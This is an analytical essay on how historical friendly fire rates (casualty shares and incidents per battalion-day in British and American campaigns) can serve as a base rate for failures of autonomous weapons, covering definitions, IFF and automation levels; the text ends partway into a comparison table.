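# Friendly fire base rates as a reference class for failures of autonomous weapons

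## What do friendly fire, base rates and autonomous weapons mean here?

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is an attack on one's own or allied forces, whether by people or weapons, that was meant for an enemy. Armed forces have always done it, and for some wars they have counted the victims and investigated the worst cases. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input. Simple ones have existed for decades. Newer ones rely more on software to find targets and tell enemies from friends.

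A force about to field an autonomous weapon would want to know how likely the weapon is to hit people on the force's own side. A new weapon has almost no history, so a natural starting estimate is how often forces hit their own side with older weapons. The force can then adjust that estimate as evidence about the new weapon comes in. The quality of the starting estimate depends heavily on what was counted, and the terms "friendly fire", "base rate" and "autonomous weapon" are less precise than they sound.

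### What counts as friendly fire

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress after the 1991 Gulf War, found no universally accepted definition of friendly fire. In the broadest and oldest usage, a victim of friendly fire is anyone hurt by a weapon from their own side, other than the one they are operating. This includes infantry hit by a faulty artillery shell from their own side that drops short, but a gunner killed when the shell bursts in the gun is the victim of an accident. The narrowest usage covers only intentional attacks on a mistaken target. The US Army's training command had adopted a definition of this kind, covering fire on friendly people or equipment while "believing that you are engaging the enemy". The Army did not always follow this definition, since some of the incidents it listed as Gulf War fratricide would have been accidents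 under it.

The Office of Technology Assessment excluded only purely mechanical malfunctions. It thought this choice made little difference, since few cases came from equipment failure alone. That is reasonable for weapons fired by a person, but less obviously right for a weapon that fires by itself, because the Army's test depends on what the shooter believed, and with a machine, an investigator has no belief to ask about. If targeting software labels a friendly truck as hostile, one investigator may call it a misidentification and another a malfunction.

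The term "friendly fire" does not cover accidents, the deliberate killing of comrades or harm to civilians. Abraham (2026) notes in *Iran war* that mechanical failures and collisions generally go into a separate category. But accidents can be hard to separate from friendly fire. In 1942 Japanese hits sank the American destroyer *Walke* off Guadalcanal, and its depth charges exploded at their set depth, as designed, killing many of its crew in the water. American weapons killed American sailors, but no one had fired those weapons. The deliberate killing of comrades, which American soldiers in Vietnam called "fragging", is murder, even if the wounds are similar. Harm to civilians has its own law and records, though mistaken attacks on civilians often have the same causes as those on friendly troops.

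National definitions of friendly fire differ on whether the shooter must have meant to hit the target, whether neutral people can be victims, and whether an incident counts only if someone dies or also if someone is wounded or equipment is damaged. Some analysts use "fratricide" only for fatal cases. Two countries can therefore report different totals for the same campaign even if both count correctly.

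The terminology changed again in December 2026, after one American aircraft mistakenly targeted another near the Strait of Hormuz. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would now say "incorrect targeting." Frank (2026), in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, quotes his reason: "There is nothing 'friendly' about so-called friendly fire." Parnell defined the new term as any engagement of US or allied forces by friendly units. The phrase itself is narrower because it points to one cause, and a shell that falls short because of a bad powder charge involves no targeting error. Nearly all of the historical record uses the older term.

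### How forces tell friend from enemy

Combat identification is the process of deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral. It draws on eyesight, radar, radio reports, maps and knowledge of who should be where. One component is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio question-and-answer system by which an aircraft or vehicle shows that it is friendly. IFF comes up in almost every investigation of an aircraft shot down by its own side.

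The shooter uses a device called an interrogator to send a coded query towards an unknown object. If the object carries a working transponder with the right code, the transponder sends back a coded reply. The interrogator checks the reply and, if it is valid, identifies the object as a friend.

Both the query and the reply need encryption. An enemy who could fake the reply would pass through the defences as a friend, and one who could fake the query would make friendly aircraft reveal their positions. An enemy could also record a genuine query and replay it, so the code has to change often. The current American military version is Mode 5. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), describes it as a replacement for Mode 4 that addresses known shortcomings. According to Asia Times, Mode 4 changed its code once a day and Mode 5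 does so every few seconds.

If no reply comes back, the shooter has learned little. The object may be hostile, but it may also be an airliner, or a friend whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. The crew can only class it as unknown, and what they do next depends on their rules of engagement, the orders that set out when they may fire. The Office of Technology Assessment describes two opposite cases. An interceptor pilot defending a wide area assumes that an unknown aircraft may be a friend, and holds fire until something marks it as an enemy. The defenders of an aircraft carrier assume that unknowns are enemies, so a returning Navy pilot has to prove otherwise, and a dead transponder can be fatal.

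IFF and large insignia painted on tank roofs are cooperative methods, which work only if the target takes part. Non-cooperative methods use features that can be detected whether or not the target takes part, such as its shape, engine, radar echo or radio emissions. They can positively identify an enemy, which cooperative methods cannot do, but they need a large library of signatures and are less reliable when both sides use the same hardware. In the Gulf War, Syria fought in the American-led coalition with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France.

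No identification device is perfect, and how much its errors matter depends on what stands beside it. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that human eyes and common sense prevent most potential fratricide, so a device that is right 90 per cent of the time is good enough as one last check and disastrous as a replacement. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose crews meet 1,000 friendly vehicles and recognise 990 of them unaided. A device that catches nine friends in ten, applied to the remaining ten, leaves one vehicle in danger. The same device working alone leaves a hundred. (The sum assumes that the device and the crews fail for unrelated reasons. Where dust or confusion defeats both at once, the extra check is worth less.)

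### Degrees of automation

How many of those other checks survive depends on the part a human plays in each shot. Three arrangements cover most weapons.

A human may have to approve every engagement, even when software helps to find and follow the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike in which each drone has its own pilot and a commander decides whether to attack.

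In supervised operation, the machine engages by itself unless a human stops it in time. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles, can work this way. In its automatic mode, it searches, tracks and fires while the crew watches and can stop it. This safeguard is very useful if the crew has two minutes to think, but much less so if they have only five seconds.

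Some autonomous weapons operate with no human taking part after activation. A landmine is the crudest example. Whoever lays it chooses the place, and then anything heavy enough sets it off, whether friendly or enemy.

These arrangements describe formal authority, but practice can differ. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. An operator who sees "hostile" on a screen, has seconds to act and has been trained to trust the system may approve the shot almost by reflex. The machine's label then determines the decision, even though a person formally makes it. Past incidents with a human at the controls can therefore be more informative about autonomous weapons than the formal rules would suggest.

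### Which weapons are autonomous

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system much as this section does, as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. The definition explicitly includes supervised systems that an operator can override. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view and note that it is broad enough to cover missile interception systems, landmines, and missiles that home on radar transmitters. Air defence has therefore clearly been within the category for decades.

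In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international forums used no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. On 4 September, a group of government experts adopted one by consensus in the final report that its chair later presented at the United Nations. It covers *lethal* autonomous weapons, meaning those that can identify, select and engage targets with fatal results without a human operator taking part. An earlier draft, the group's *Rolling Text* (2025), specified that a weapon is not excluded merely because a human set the target parameters beforehand. A United Nations transcript records a related understanding that a weapon is still covered if it picks its own targets within some class of objects.

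These definitions classify a weapon by what it *can* do. An air defence battery with an automatic mode falls under the American definition even when its crew fires every missile by hand. That makes sense for regulation, since the crew can turn the automatic mode on. Anyone counting past failures also has to record which mode was on, or they will confuse the crew's decisions with the machine's.

Lundgren and Wood also point out that if an autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets, the definition, read strictly, excludes a broken weapon that has lost this ability. They add the words "if properly functioning" so that a faulty weapon still counts as an autonomous weapon.

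Stricter definitions of autonomous weapons would leave hardly any past cases to learn from. For some years, Britain's defence ministry described autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

The American definition may change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. CSIS wants the updated directive to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once, as well as the drones. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter wording within the existing scheme because people routinely mix up its categories.

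### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a defined set of past cases, per stated unit of exposure. Exposure is the denominator and measures how much opportunity the event had to happen. If a cyclist has had 12 punctures in 6,000 kilometres, her base rate is one per 500 kilometres, and the kilometres are the exposure. "Four punctures a year" would be less useful because it would mislead a friend who rides twice as far. The *share* of her breakdowns that were punctures is a different kind of number, because it rises if she replaces an unreliable chain, even though she gets no more punctures than before.

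Now she plans a 100-kilometre ride on a new make of tyre. From her record, she estimates the chance of a puncture at a little under one in five. That estimate is her prior, the probability she assigns before she has any evidence about the new tyre. Her past rides are the reference class, the set of past cases she judges similar enough to the new ride to use in forecasting it.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people predict badly because they reason from the details of the case and neglect how similar cases turned out. They proposed choosing a reference class first, looking at the spread of its outcomes, and only then adjusting for what is special about the case. In the 2000s Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, turned this into a method for large construction projects called reference class forecasting. In a set of 258 transport projects that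 he and colleagues had collected, rail schemes overran their budgets by about 45 per cent on average and roads by about 20 per cent. A planner using the method would start from the rail figure when estimating the overrun on a new railway, however confident the engineers were.

The weak point is the choice of class. The cyclist's ride belongs with her other rides, but also with rides on gravel, rides in the rain and rides on that make of tyre, and each of those classes has its own puncture rate. She can't determine which to use from the arithmetic alone. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach, in 1949, advised using the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. The advice is sensible but leaves a trade-off, because the cases in a narrower class are more alike but there are fewer of them.

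A new autonomous air defence system belongs to several reference classes: all weapons that have hit their own side, surface-to-air missiles, missile batteries in automatic mode, and batteries in automatic mode with many friendly aircraft overhead. The last class resembles the new system most closely but contains very few incidents.

### The outcome to forecast

A forecast also needs a precisely defined event. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy uses the term "unintended engagement" for force that does "damage to persons or objects that human operators did not intend" to target, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The causes it lists include jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The term also covers excessive harm to civilians, which makes it too broad for a question about friendly fire. The event to forecast here is an autonomous weapon harming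 its own operators or their allies, whether through misidentification, malfunction or loss of control.

Misidentification includes a weapon classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile. It also includes a weapon attacking friendly troops because a headquarters drew the engagement zone in the wrong place, since the weapon treated friendly troops as targets regardless of who made the mistake. A gun that keeps firing as it swings past its target has malfunctioned. Loss of control includes cases where a recall order fails to reach the weapon, or where an enemy's false signals steer it back towards the forces that launched it.

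If all three count as one outcome, rates taken from much of the record of human friendly fire will be too low, because they leave out pure malfunctions. Separating malfunctions from mistakes would be worse, because when software controls the weapon, the distinction often depends on who is investigating.

Harm also has to mean more than death. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. Abraham reports that all six crew members ejected safely, so counting only deaths would put the harm at zero.

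## What share of a force's casualties comes from its own weapons?

Most public discussion of friendly fire uses the casualty share, the percentage of a force's dead and wounded that its own side's weapons caused. Until the 1990s, military writers usually put it at about 2 per cent. Doctors who examined the wounds and questioned witnesses arrived at 10 to 20 per cent, sometimes for the same war. The evidence for the higher range is much better. Neither figure measures the chance that a soldier or a weapon will attack a friend, because the share also depends on how many casualties the enemy inflicts.

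### Where "2 per cent" came from

In *Amicicide* (1982), a study for the US Army's staff college, Shrader collected 269 friendly fire incidents, mostly from the Second World War, with nearly 4,000 casualties in total. He concluded that friendly fire accounted for "something less than 2 percent of all casualties in battle".

A collection of incidents gives a number of victims but not the total casualties needed to calculate a percentage. For that, Shrader had only fragmentary official statistics, which he called "slim and slippery". In Korean War records, 1.6 per cent of American casualties were listed under "accidents in the use of own weapons", but he did not know what that heading included. In Vietnam records, 2.85 per cent of deaths from hostile action were listed under "misadventure". In a survey of the first hundred men wounded in Korea, two were victims of friendly fire.

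His other clue was a French figure from the First World War. General Alexandre Percin, a former inspector of artillery training, had written a polemic about French guns killing French infantry. *Friendly Fire* (Sa'adah, 1992), an Army doctor's review of the evidence, retraces his calculation. In a 1915 survey of rear hospitals, French guns had caused 2.2 per cent of the artillery wounds. Percin applied that rate to France's 3.3 million artillery casualties and got roughly 75,000 men. Percin thought the rate was "certainly far below reality", but used it because everyone in a bitter argument over the losses would accept it.

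Shrader divided the 75,000 by France's 4.9 million casualties of every kind and got 1.5 per cent. That figure excludes French soldiers hit by French rifles, machine guns or tanks, and it is based on a rate that Percin considered far too low.

In 1992 Shrader withdrew his 2 per cent estimate in an interview with Sa'adah, and the next year he told the *Washington Post* that it "wasn't by any means scientifically derived". By then other writers had repeated it, and its origin is still easy to misremember. The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion*, a post by a group of military historians, tentatively credits it to Beebe and DeBakey, who wrote a standard work on casualties in the Second World War. But their book draws on a survey in which American weapons caused 219 of 1,788 American casualties, or 12 per cent.

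### What doctors found

In a casualty survey, investigators try to establish whose fire caused each casualty in a unit, battle or period. Such surveys are rare, partly because the wounded leave the division's medical posts within about three days, and investigators have to reach them before then.

James Hopkins, a battalion surgeon, carried out one survey largely on his own initiative to find out whether body armour would save lives. He served with American infantry on New Georgia, in the Solomon Islands, in 1943 and in Burma in 1944. He kept a diary of the wounds of his units' casualties, who passed through his aid station, and interviewed survivors after each campaign to fill the gaps.

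Hopkins attributed 18 per cent of the casualties to American weapons. Some of these were accidents. One soldier shot himself when a twig caught the trigger of his submachine gun, and an ammunition crate that had torn loose from its parachute killed another man. Sa'adah reviewed the published case notes, removed the accidents to fit the Army's narrow modern definition, and still got 14 per cent. Hopkins had written at the time that senior commanders probably did not know how large the problem was, and half a century later he could not recall anyone asking him about it.

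On Bougainville, also in the Solomons, the Army assigned three surgeons, a pathologist and three technicians to study the casualties of two divisions. All the wounded went to one hospital, most within hours, except men who went straight back to duty. The team interviewed and X-rayed the wounded, had weapons specialists identify the metal from their wounds, and autopsied about a quarter of the dead.

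The largest survey comes from Vietnam, where about 125 people collected nearly 6,000 cases between 1967 and 1969. They were studying wounds and munitions and never tabulated which side had fired. Sa'adah estimated the share from friendly fire by counting the casualties from four weapons that the enemy was unlikely to have: the M16 rifle, the M79 grenade launcher, the Claymore mine and artillery.

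Steinweg's 1994 paper for the Army War College, *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, added several smaller samples. The table lists the main ones, along with a Canadian study that the Dupuy Institute describes. It uses the narrow definition where Sa'adah could apply it.

| Survey | Cases | How the source of fire was established | Share from own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid station log, US 2nd Division, France, 1918 | 82 casualties | A doctor noted the cause for each patient, but did not separate friendly from enemy shellfire | At least 10% |
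| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 casualties | Battalion surgeon's records and interviews | 14% (13% of deaths, 14% of wounded) |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 casualties | Interviews, X-rays, identification of metal fragments, some autopsies | 12% (15% of deaths, 11% of wounded) |
| Bougainville autopsies, 1944 | 91 deaths from the same campaign | Autopsy | 24% |
| Canadian study, north-west Europe, 1945 | Not given | Fragments removed from casualties | 7–21%, friendly artillery only |
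| One US regiment, Korea, July 1950 | 44 bullet casualties | Punch-card casualty records | 7%, bullets only |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 casualties | Type of weapon | 11% |
| Vietnam autopsies, 1967–68 | 500 consecutive deaths | Type of weapon | 10% |
| Panama, 1989 | 23 deaths, 310 wounded | Official counts | 13% of deaths, 5–12% of wounded |

The three largest samples of killed and wounded together (New Georgia and Burma, Bougainville, and Vietnam) all fall between 11 and 14 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that 15 to 20 per cent might be normal, which goes beyond its own table of surveys. It relied partly on unpublished estimates for Vietnam reported in the press. Its text also gives 24 per cent as the share of deaths on Bougainville, but that figure covers only the autopsied bodies. The share for all deaths in the campaign was 15 per cent. The pathologist may have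 caught cases that the rest of the team missed. But the team chose which bodies to autopsy according to its workload and the condition of the remains, so the sample was not random, and with only 91 bodies, chance could account for much of the gap.

### How far small surveys generalise

In Hopkins's survey, 49 of 353 casualties came from friendly fire. If the casualties were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share would run from about 10 to 18 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger, because one shell or burst of fire often hits several people.

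Very large incidents make small surveys even less reliable. Near Saint-Lô in Normandy on 25 July 1944, American bombers hit their own infantry, killing 111 and wounding 490, twelve times as many friendly fire casualties as Hopkins recorded in two campaigns. Most small surveys will miss such a day and may give a share below the long-run average, while any that include one will give a very high share.

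The surveys also cover a narrow set of conditions. Most of the men were American infantry fighting at close quarters in jungle, where units often did not know exactly where they or their neighbours were. The Canadian study is useful because it covers a different army in a European campaign with heavy artillery, but its range of 7 to 21 per cent is wide enough to be consistent with nearly everything else in the table.

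The Vietnam figures could be too high, because the enemy captured some M16s and used them. In a companion study of 56 deaths, M16 bullets killed eleven men. The case notes attribute four of these deaths to friendly fire and one to an enemy sniper, and leave the other six unexplained. The figures could also be too low, because Sa'adah left out every casualty from grenades and mortars, which both sides used and which often caused friendly fire. Those casualties made up more than a fifth of the total.

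The surveys were small, but the doctors were studying wounds, body armour and the effects of weapons, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate friendly fire. A share of 10 to 15 per cent is a fair summary for American ground troops in heavy fighting in the mid-twentieth century, but applying it to anyone else is a guess. Steinweg multiplied a 10 per cent share by American casualties in the two World Wars, Korea and Vietnam and got about 177,000 friendly fire casualties for the century, roughly 91,000 of them in the Second World War. Shrader had applied his 2 per cent to that same war and got 15,480. Both men took a percentage from a few thousand cases at most and applied it to hundreds of thousands.

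The range of 10 to 15 per cent has since become a standard figure. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Combat Identification*, a British report to Parliament, credits it to historical research in the United States and so adds no new evidence for it. Two American analysts, Charles Hawkins and Eugene Visco, reviewed the data in the 1990s and pressed for a full study, but Lawrence reports in *Four Friendly Fire Reports* that they could not get the Pentagon to fund it.

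### Why unit records undercount

In the official statistics for Vietnam, "misadventure" accounted for under 3 per cent of deaths from hostile action, while the figure from the autopsies was 10 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two sources cover different periods and units, and some friendly fire was classified as "accidental self-destruction". Even so, a gap of more than threefold is hard to explain unless many cases were wrongly attributed to the enemy.

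Often nobody knew at the time whose weapons had caused a casualty. After a night battle off Guadalcanal in 1942, the crew of the American cruiser *Atlanta* found nineteen hits marked with green dye. American warships carried some dyed shells, a different colour for each ship, so that gunners could tell their own splashes from those of other ships firing at the same target. Another American cruiser, the *San Francisco*, used green. Without the dye, the crew would have had good reason to blame the Japanese.

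Medical staff recorded casualties far from where they happened and did not usually ask who had fired. They noted a bullet or shell wound because that was what they had to treat, and clerks then added up the reports. For the Korean War, the Army transferred its casualty data to punch cards that had room for fifty items per person but mostly gave the cause of a wound as a broad category, such as small arms or fragments. A study of one division's cards found three bullet wounds listed under friendly weapons, but it could identify the weapon in fewer than half of its cases. Steinweg found no clear requirement to report friendly fire in Army regulations before 1985.

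Even when people knew that friendly fire had caused casualties, they had reasons to stay silent. Shrader lists several, including a commander's reputation, the survivors' morale, the honours and benefits due to the dead, and a wish to avoid quarrels with supporting units. In 1758, two British detachments fired on each other at dusk in Pennsylvania, killing at least 13 men. Colonel George Washington, who commanded one of them, did not mention the circumstances in his reports the next day. He first wrote about them nearly thirty years later, while correcting a draft of his biography, and in his version the other detachment fired first.

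Militaries still have incentives to underreport friendly fire. StrategyPage's *Morale* (2007) reports that the US Marine Corps had counted two friendly fire incidents with 19 casualties since 2001. The Army's concealment of how Pat Tillman, a soldier and former football star, had died in Afghanistan then caused a public scandal. Within two months, the Marines revised their count to 23 incidents and 82 casualties.

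Troops also sometimes mistake enemy fire for their own side's. In January 1945 an American battalion advancing on a German-held town reported that its own artillery was hitting it, and the gunners stopped. The shells were coming from German tanks, whose crews had waited for the American barrage so that their fire would look like part of it. Most known causes of error, though, lead to undercounts of friendly fire.

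Better record-keeping helps only with the friendly fire cases that someone recognises. Britain's defence ministry has built a database of incidents since 1950, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, but such a database can only give a minimum count.

### The Gulf War and the invasion of Iraq

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 Americans, or 24 per cent of those who died in combat, and wounded another 72. These 107 casualties were 17 per cent of the 615 American battle casualties (613 in some official tables). The public was shocked because the only familiar figure for comparison was 2 per cent.

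The Office of Technology Assessment listed four explanations for such a high share:

- Total American losses were very low, so a modest number of friendly fire deaths made up a large part of them.
- The war was too short for troops to learn from experience and bring the average down.
- American forces dominated so completely that nearly all the fire on the battlefield was their own.
- American tanks fired depleted uranium shells, which leave a distinctive trace, so investigators could prove cases that would have gone unnoticed in earlier wars.

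The explanation about experience is the weakest. Inexperienced troops do fire on their own side, and on New Georgia friendly fire caused every casualty of the first night. But Sa'adah found no evidence in the surveys that the overall toll fell as units gained experience. The uranium traces help explain why the Gulf War looked so much worse than earlier wars, but the cases they revealed were real. The other two explanations are much the same, since in both the enemy inflicted few losses.

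Even the Gulf War count was incomplete. Investigators concentrated on suspicious cases, such as hits on tanks that only American weapons could have destroyed, and did not establish the source of every wound, so Sa'adah treats the totals as minimums. A stricter definition of friendly fire would lower the figure. The 35 deaths include seven Marines killed by a missile that malfunctioned in flight and a soldier killed by an artillery round that burst too early. If these eight count as accidents, friendly fire caused a little under 20 per cent of the remaining combat deaths.

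For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the share of casualties from friendly fire depends heavily on whether the denominator includes accidents. The figures below cover 21 March to 30 April.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Killed by the enemy | 90 | 8 |
| Killed by friendly fire | 19 | 6 |
| Accidents | 30 | 17 |
| Natural or unconfirmed causes | 0 | 2 |
| Friendly fire as a share of all deaths | 14% (19 of 139) | 18% (6 of 33) |
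| Friendly fire as a share of combat deaths | 17% (19 of 109) | 43% (6 of 14) |

The 24 per cent from 1991 is a share of combat deaths, so the comparable American figure is 17 per cent. Using 14 per cent would overstate the improvement.

Excluding accidents more than doubles the British share, because they caused over half of the British deaths. But fourteen combat deaths are too few to give a meaningful percentage. Six of them were from friendly fire, which is statistically compatible with a long-run share anywhere from about 18 to 71 per cent. Two of those six were the crew of a Tornado jet that an American Patriot missile battery shot down. Without that engagement, the share would have been a third.

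More recent figures are scarce. In December 2023 the Israeli military said that 20 of the 105 soldiers it had lost in its ground offensive in Gaza had died from friendly fire or accidents. Israeli forces had mistaken 13 of them, or 12 per cent of the deaths, for the enemy. The other seven died from stray or accidental shots, vehicles, or fragments from Israeli demolitions. Counting all 20 as friendly fire, as some news reports do, gives 19 per cent. Neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes its casualties by cause, so there is no reliable share for their war, the largest of the period.

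### Why a casualty share is not an error rate

If *F* is the number of people a force loses to its own side and *E* is the number it loses to the enemy, the casualty share is *F* / (*F* + *E*). An error rate would divide *F*, or the number of mistaken attacks, by exposure. The casualty share does not adjust for exposure, and it falls as losses to the enemy rise.

Suppose an army loses 1,000 soldiers in a campaign, 20 of them to friendly fire. In a second campaign of the same length, with the same number of engagements, it again loses 20 soldiers to friendly fire, but the enemy kills only a tenth as many as before.

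| | Killed by own side | Killed by enemy | Friendly fire share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enemy | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Weak enemy | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Weak enemy, half as many friendly fire deaths | 10 | 98 | 9% |

The share rises from 2 to 17 per cent even though the army is no more careless. In the last row, the army has halved its friendly fire deaths, but the share is still more than four times what it was against the strong enemy.

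In the Gulf War, the enemy killed about 111 Americans and friendly fire killed 35, or about 24 per cent of the combined total. If the Iraqis had killed 1,715, the same 35 deaths would have been 2 per cent of the total, and probably few people outside the Army would have noticed them.

Vehicle losses give an even larger contrast. At the Army's National Training Center in California, visiting units fight mock battles with lasers against a resident force that plays the enemy. In data from the 1980s, friendly direct fire accounted for about 1 per cent of the visiting units' "destroyed" vehicles. In the Gulf War, it accounted for 77 per cent of the American combat vehicles lost, according to Steinweg. The lasers may have missed some cases because they do not penetrate dust well. But the Office of Technology Assessment also points out that the resident force trained on the same ground all year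 and was highly skilled, so it destroyed many of the visitors' vehicles. The Iraqis destroyed very few American vehicles, so the difference in percentages does not mean that American crews were 77 times as error-prone in the Gulf.

The share can reach 100 per cent when there is no enemy present. In August 1943, 35,000 American and Canadian troops landed in fog on Kiska, in the Aleutian Islands, expecting a hard fight, but the Japanese had already left. Steinweg gives the toll as 28 dead and 50 wounded and counts all of it as friendly fire, though other accounts blame Japanese booby traps for part of it. Either way, the percentage on Kiska does not measure how often nervous soldiers fire on each other, because no enemy troops were there to add to the total.

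This is a particular problem for forecasts about autonomous weapons. One reason to field them is to keep soldiers out of the enemy's reach. An army that succeeds will lose fewer people to the enemy, so its friendly fire share will rise even if the new weapons attack their own side as often as the soldiers they replaced.

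## How often does friendly fire happen for a given amount of fighting?

The number of friendly fire incidents per unit of fighting is a closer measure of error than friendly fire's share of casualties. Calculating it requires a fairly complete list of incidents and some measure of how much fighting there was, and armed forces have seldom kept either. Britain has probably done the most work on this. In three campaigns between 1982 and 2003, its ground forces had one known incident for every 4 to 14 days that a battalion spent in combat, though many of these incidents injured nobody.

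### The British catalogue

After the 1991 Gulf War, Britain's defence ministry wanted to know whether to spend money for preventing friendly fire on training, better information about where units were, or identification devices. Its scientists tried to simulate battles in which troops shot at their own side, but mainly found that they had very little data to put into the simulations. In 1996 analysts at what is now the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) began listing real incidents instead. *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts* (Syms, 2008) describes how this unofficial project grew.

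Official war diaries were little help, because the officers who keep them avoid speculating about causes. Most entries came from ordinary military history books, which typically yielded two to six incidents each. Others came from specialist studies, websites and soldiers' obituaries. For each incident, the analysts recorded what they could of the date, place, circumstances, causes and losses, and whether the victims fired back. They later rated how far they trusted each account. The first version, in 2004, drew on more than 300 sources and listed 1,318 incidents. By 2008 the list had grown to about 2,600, although the abstract of Syms's paper still gives 2,300.

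A list compiled this way partly reflects what people have written about. The Second World War accounts for 1,130 incidents, more than two-fifths of the total, and Syms attributes this to the biases of English-language books and of the contributors. Before that war, incidents were mostly written about only if they caused heavy casualties or the victim was famous. The list has a small peak in 1815 because one officer, Captain Siborne, researched the battle of Waterloo in great detail, although the fighting of 1812 to 1814 was much heavier. The 2000s were on course to have more incidents than any decade since the 1940s. Syms thinks better reporting is the likely reason, since there was more fighting in Vietnam. The raw totals therefore cannot show whether friendly fire has become more or less common.

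Half of the twentieth-century incidents involved ground forces firing on other ground forces, and another 19 per cent were air attacks on troops. Only about 5 per cent involved fire from the ground at friendly aircraft, the category that includes air defence missiles. Syms notes that narrowing the question with a few filters can reduce the catalogue's 2,600 incidents to about 35, and he thinks fewer than 30 may be too few for statistics.

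### Incidents per battalion-day

To calculate rates, Syms chose three campaigns for which Dstl thought it knew of most incidents and all the fatal ones. He measured exposure in "unit-days", where one unit-day is one battalion-sized unit (several hundred soldiers) in the field of combat for one day. The last column of the table adds a rough allowance for chance.

| British campaign | Battalion-days | Incidents | Incidents per battalion-day | 95% interval |
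|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falklands, 1982 | 242 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.05–0.13 |
| Kuwait, 1991 | 87 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.14–0.36 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 637 | 46 | 0.07 | 0.05–0.10 |

Each interval gives the underlying rates that could plausibly have produced the count. The intervals assume that incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate within each campaign, so the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A force that averages 20 incidents per campaign would therefore often have 16 or 24 by chance.

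Syms calls the three rates "broadly similar". That is fair for the Falklands and Iraq, whose intervals overlap almost completely, but Kuwait's rate was much higher. The other two campaigns together had 66 incidents in 879 battalion-days. At that rate, Kuwait's 87 battalion-days would have produced six or seven incidents, but there were 20.

Incidents are not fully independent, so the intervals are too narrow. In the Falklands, incidents clustered around the landings at San Carlos and the battle of Goose Green. If incidents in all three campaigns had come in pairs, the interval for Kuwait would run from about 0.11 to 0.42 and overlap the Falklands interval. A gap as large as the one between Kuwait and the other two campaigns would still arise by chance only about once in 500 times.

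Syms attributes the difference to tempo. The ground war in 1991 was "short and sharp". The Falklands campaign slackened between its two phases, and in 2003 the British largely took over positions from American forces and faced a weaker enemy than in 1991. The British ground fighting in Kuwait took place within five days, compared with 26 in the Falklands and about 40 in Iraq.

This is plausible, but it shows a weakness in battalion-days as a measure, since they count time in the field whether the battalion is attacking or waiting. If battalions in Kuwait opened fire three times as often each day, the rate per engagement could have been the same in all three campaigns. Testing this would require a count of engagements, which the unit-day figures do not include.

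### What counts as an incident

The incident counts also have problems. The slides for Syms's talk say they cover land incidents "including near-misses", which can mean two things. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), two British analysts who worked on a joint study with the United States, Canada and Australia, distinguish a shooter who fires at a friend and misses from one who is about to fire and realises the mistake at the last minute. Neither event leaves a body or a wreck, so investigators depend on someone admitting the mistake.

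Serious incidents were much rarer than incidents overall. Two of the six British friendly fire deaths in the 2003 campaign were in the Tornado jet and two were in one tank, so at most four incidents killed anyone on the British side, and at most three of those were on land. That is at most about one fatal land incident per 200 battalion-days, compared with one incident of any kind per 14 battalion-days.

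The number of incidents recorded in 1991 depends heavily on who counted them. The Pentagon's list, which the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted, has 28 American incidents for the whole war. Syms has 20 incidents in five days for the British force, which was about a tenth the size. Dstl's search for near misses is a more likely explanation for the difference than British troops being that much more careless. The American list does include some harmless incidents, and one in which tank crews deliberately destroyed three damaged American tanks to keep them out of Iraqi hands.

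### Is the rate a human constant?

Syms also found about 0.1 incidents per battalion-day in a sample from one division in Normandy in 1944. Since this is close to the rates for the Falklands and Iraq, he concluded that friendly fire depends more on "human factors" than on technology, at least over 60 years. If he is right, old wars are a good guide to new ones, because stressed people with poor information make mistakes at much the same rate whatever weapons they use.

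The evidence for this is thin. Syms gives no count of incidents or battalion-days for Normandy, so nobody can calculate an interval for the rate there. Harmless mistakes were also much less likely to be recorded in 1944 than in 2003, so the true rate in Normandy was probably above 0.1. If so, the rate has fallen since, and equipment may be part of the reason. New equipment can also have opposite effects that cancel out. Syms mentions that satellite navigation has helped, while thermal sights in 1991 let crews fire at "hot blobs" too far away to recognise. The sights are a technological explanation, alongside tempo, for at least part of the high rate in Kuwait.

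The figures are consistent with a rate of human error that stayed constant or fell slowly. They show that six decades of new equipment had not made friendly fire rare by 2003.

### One war, four denominators

The 1991 war is a good case for comparing measures, because analysts have applied most of them to it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
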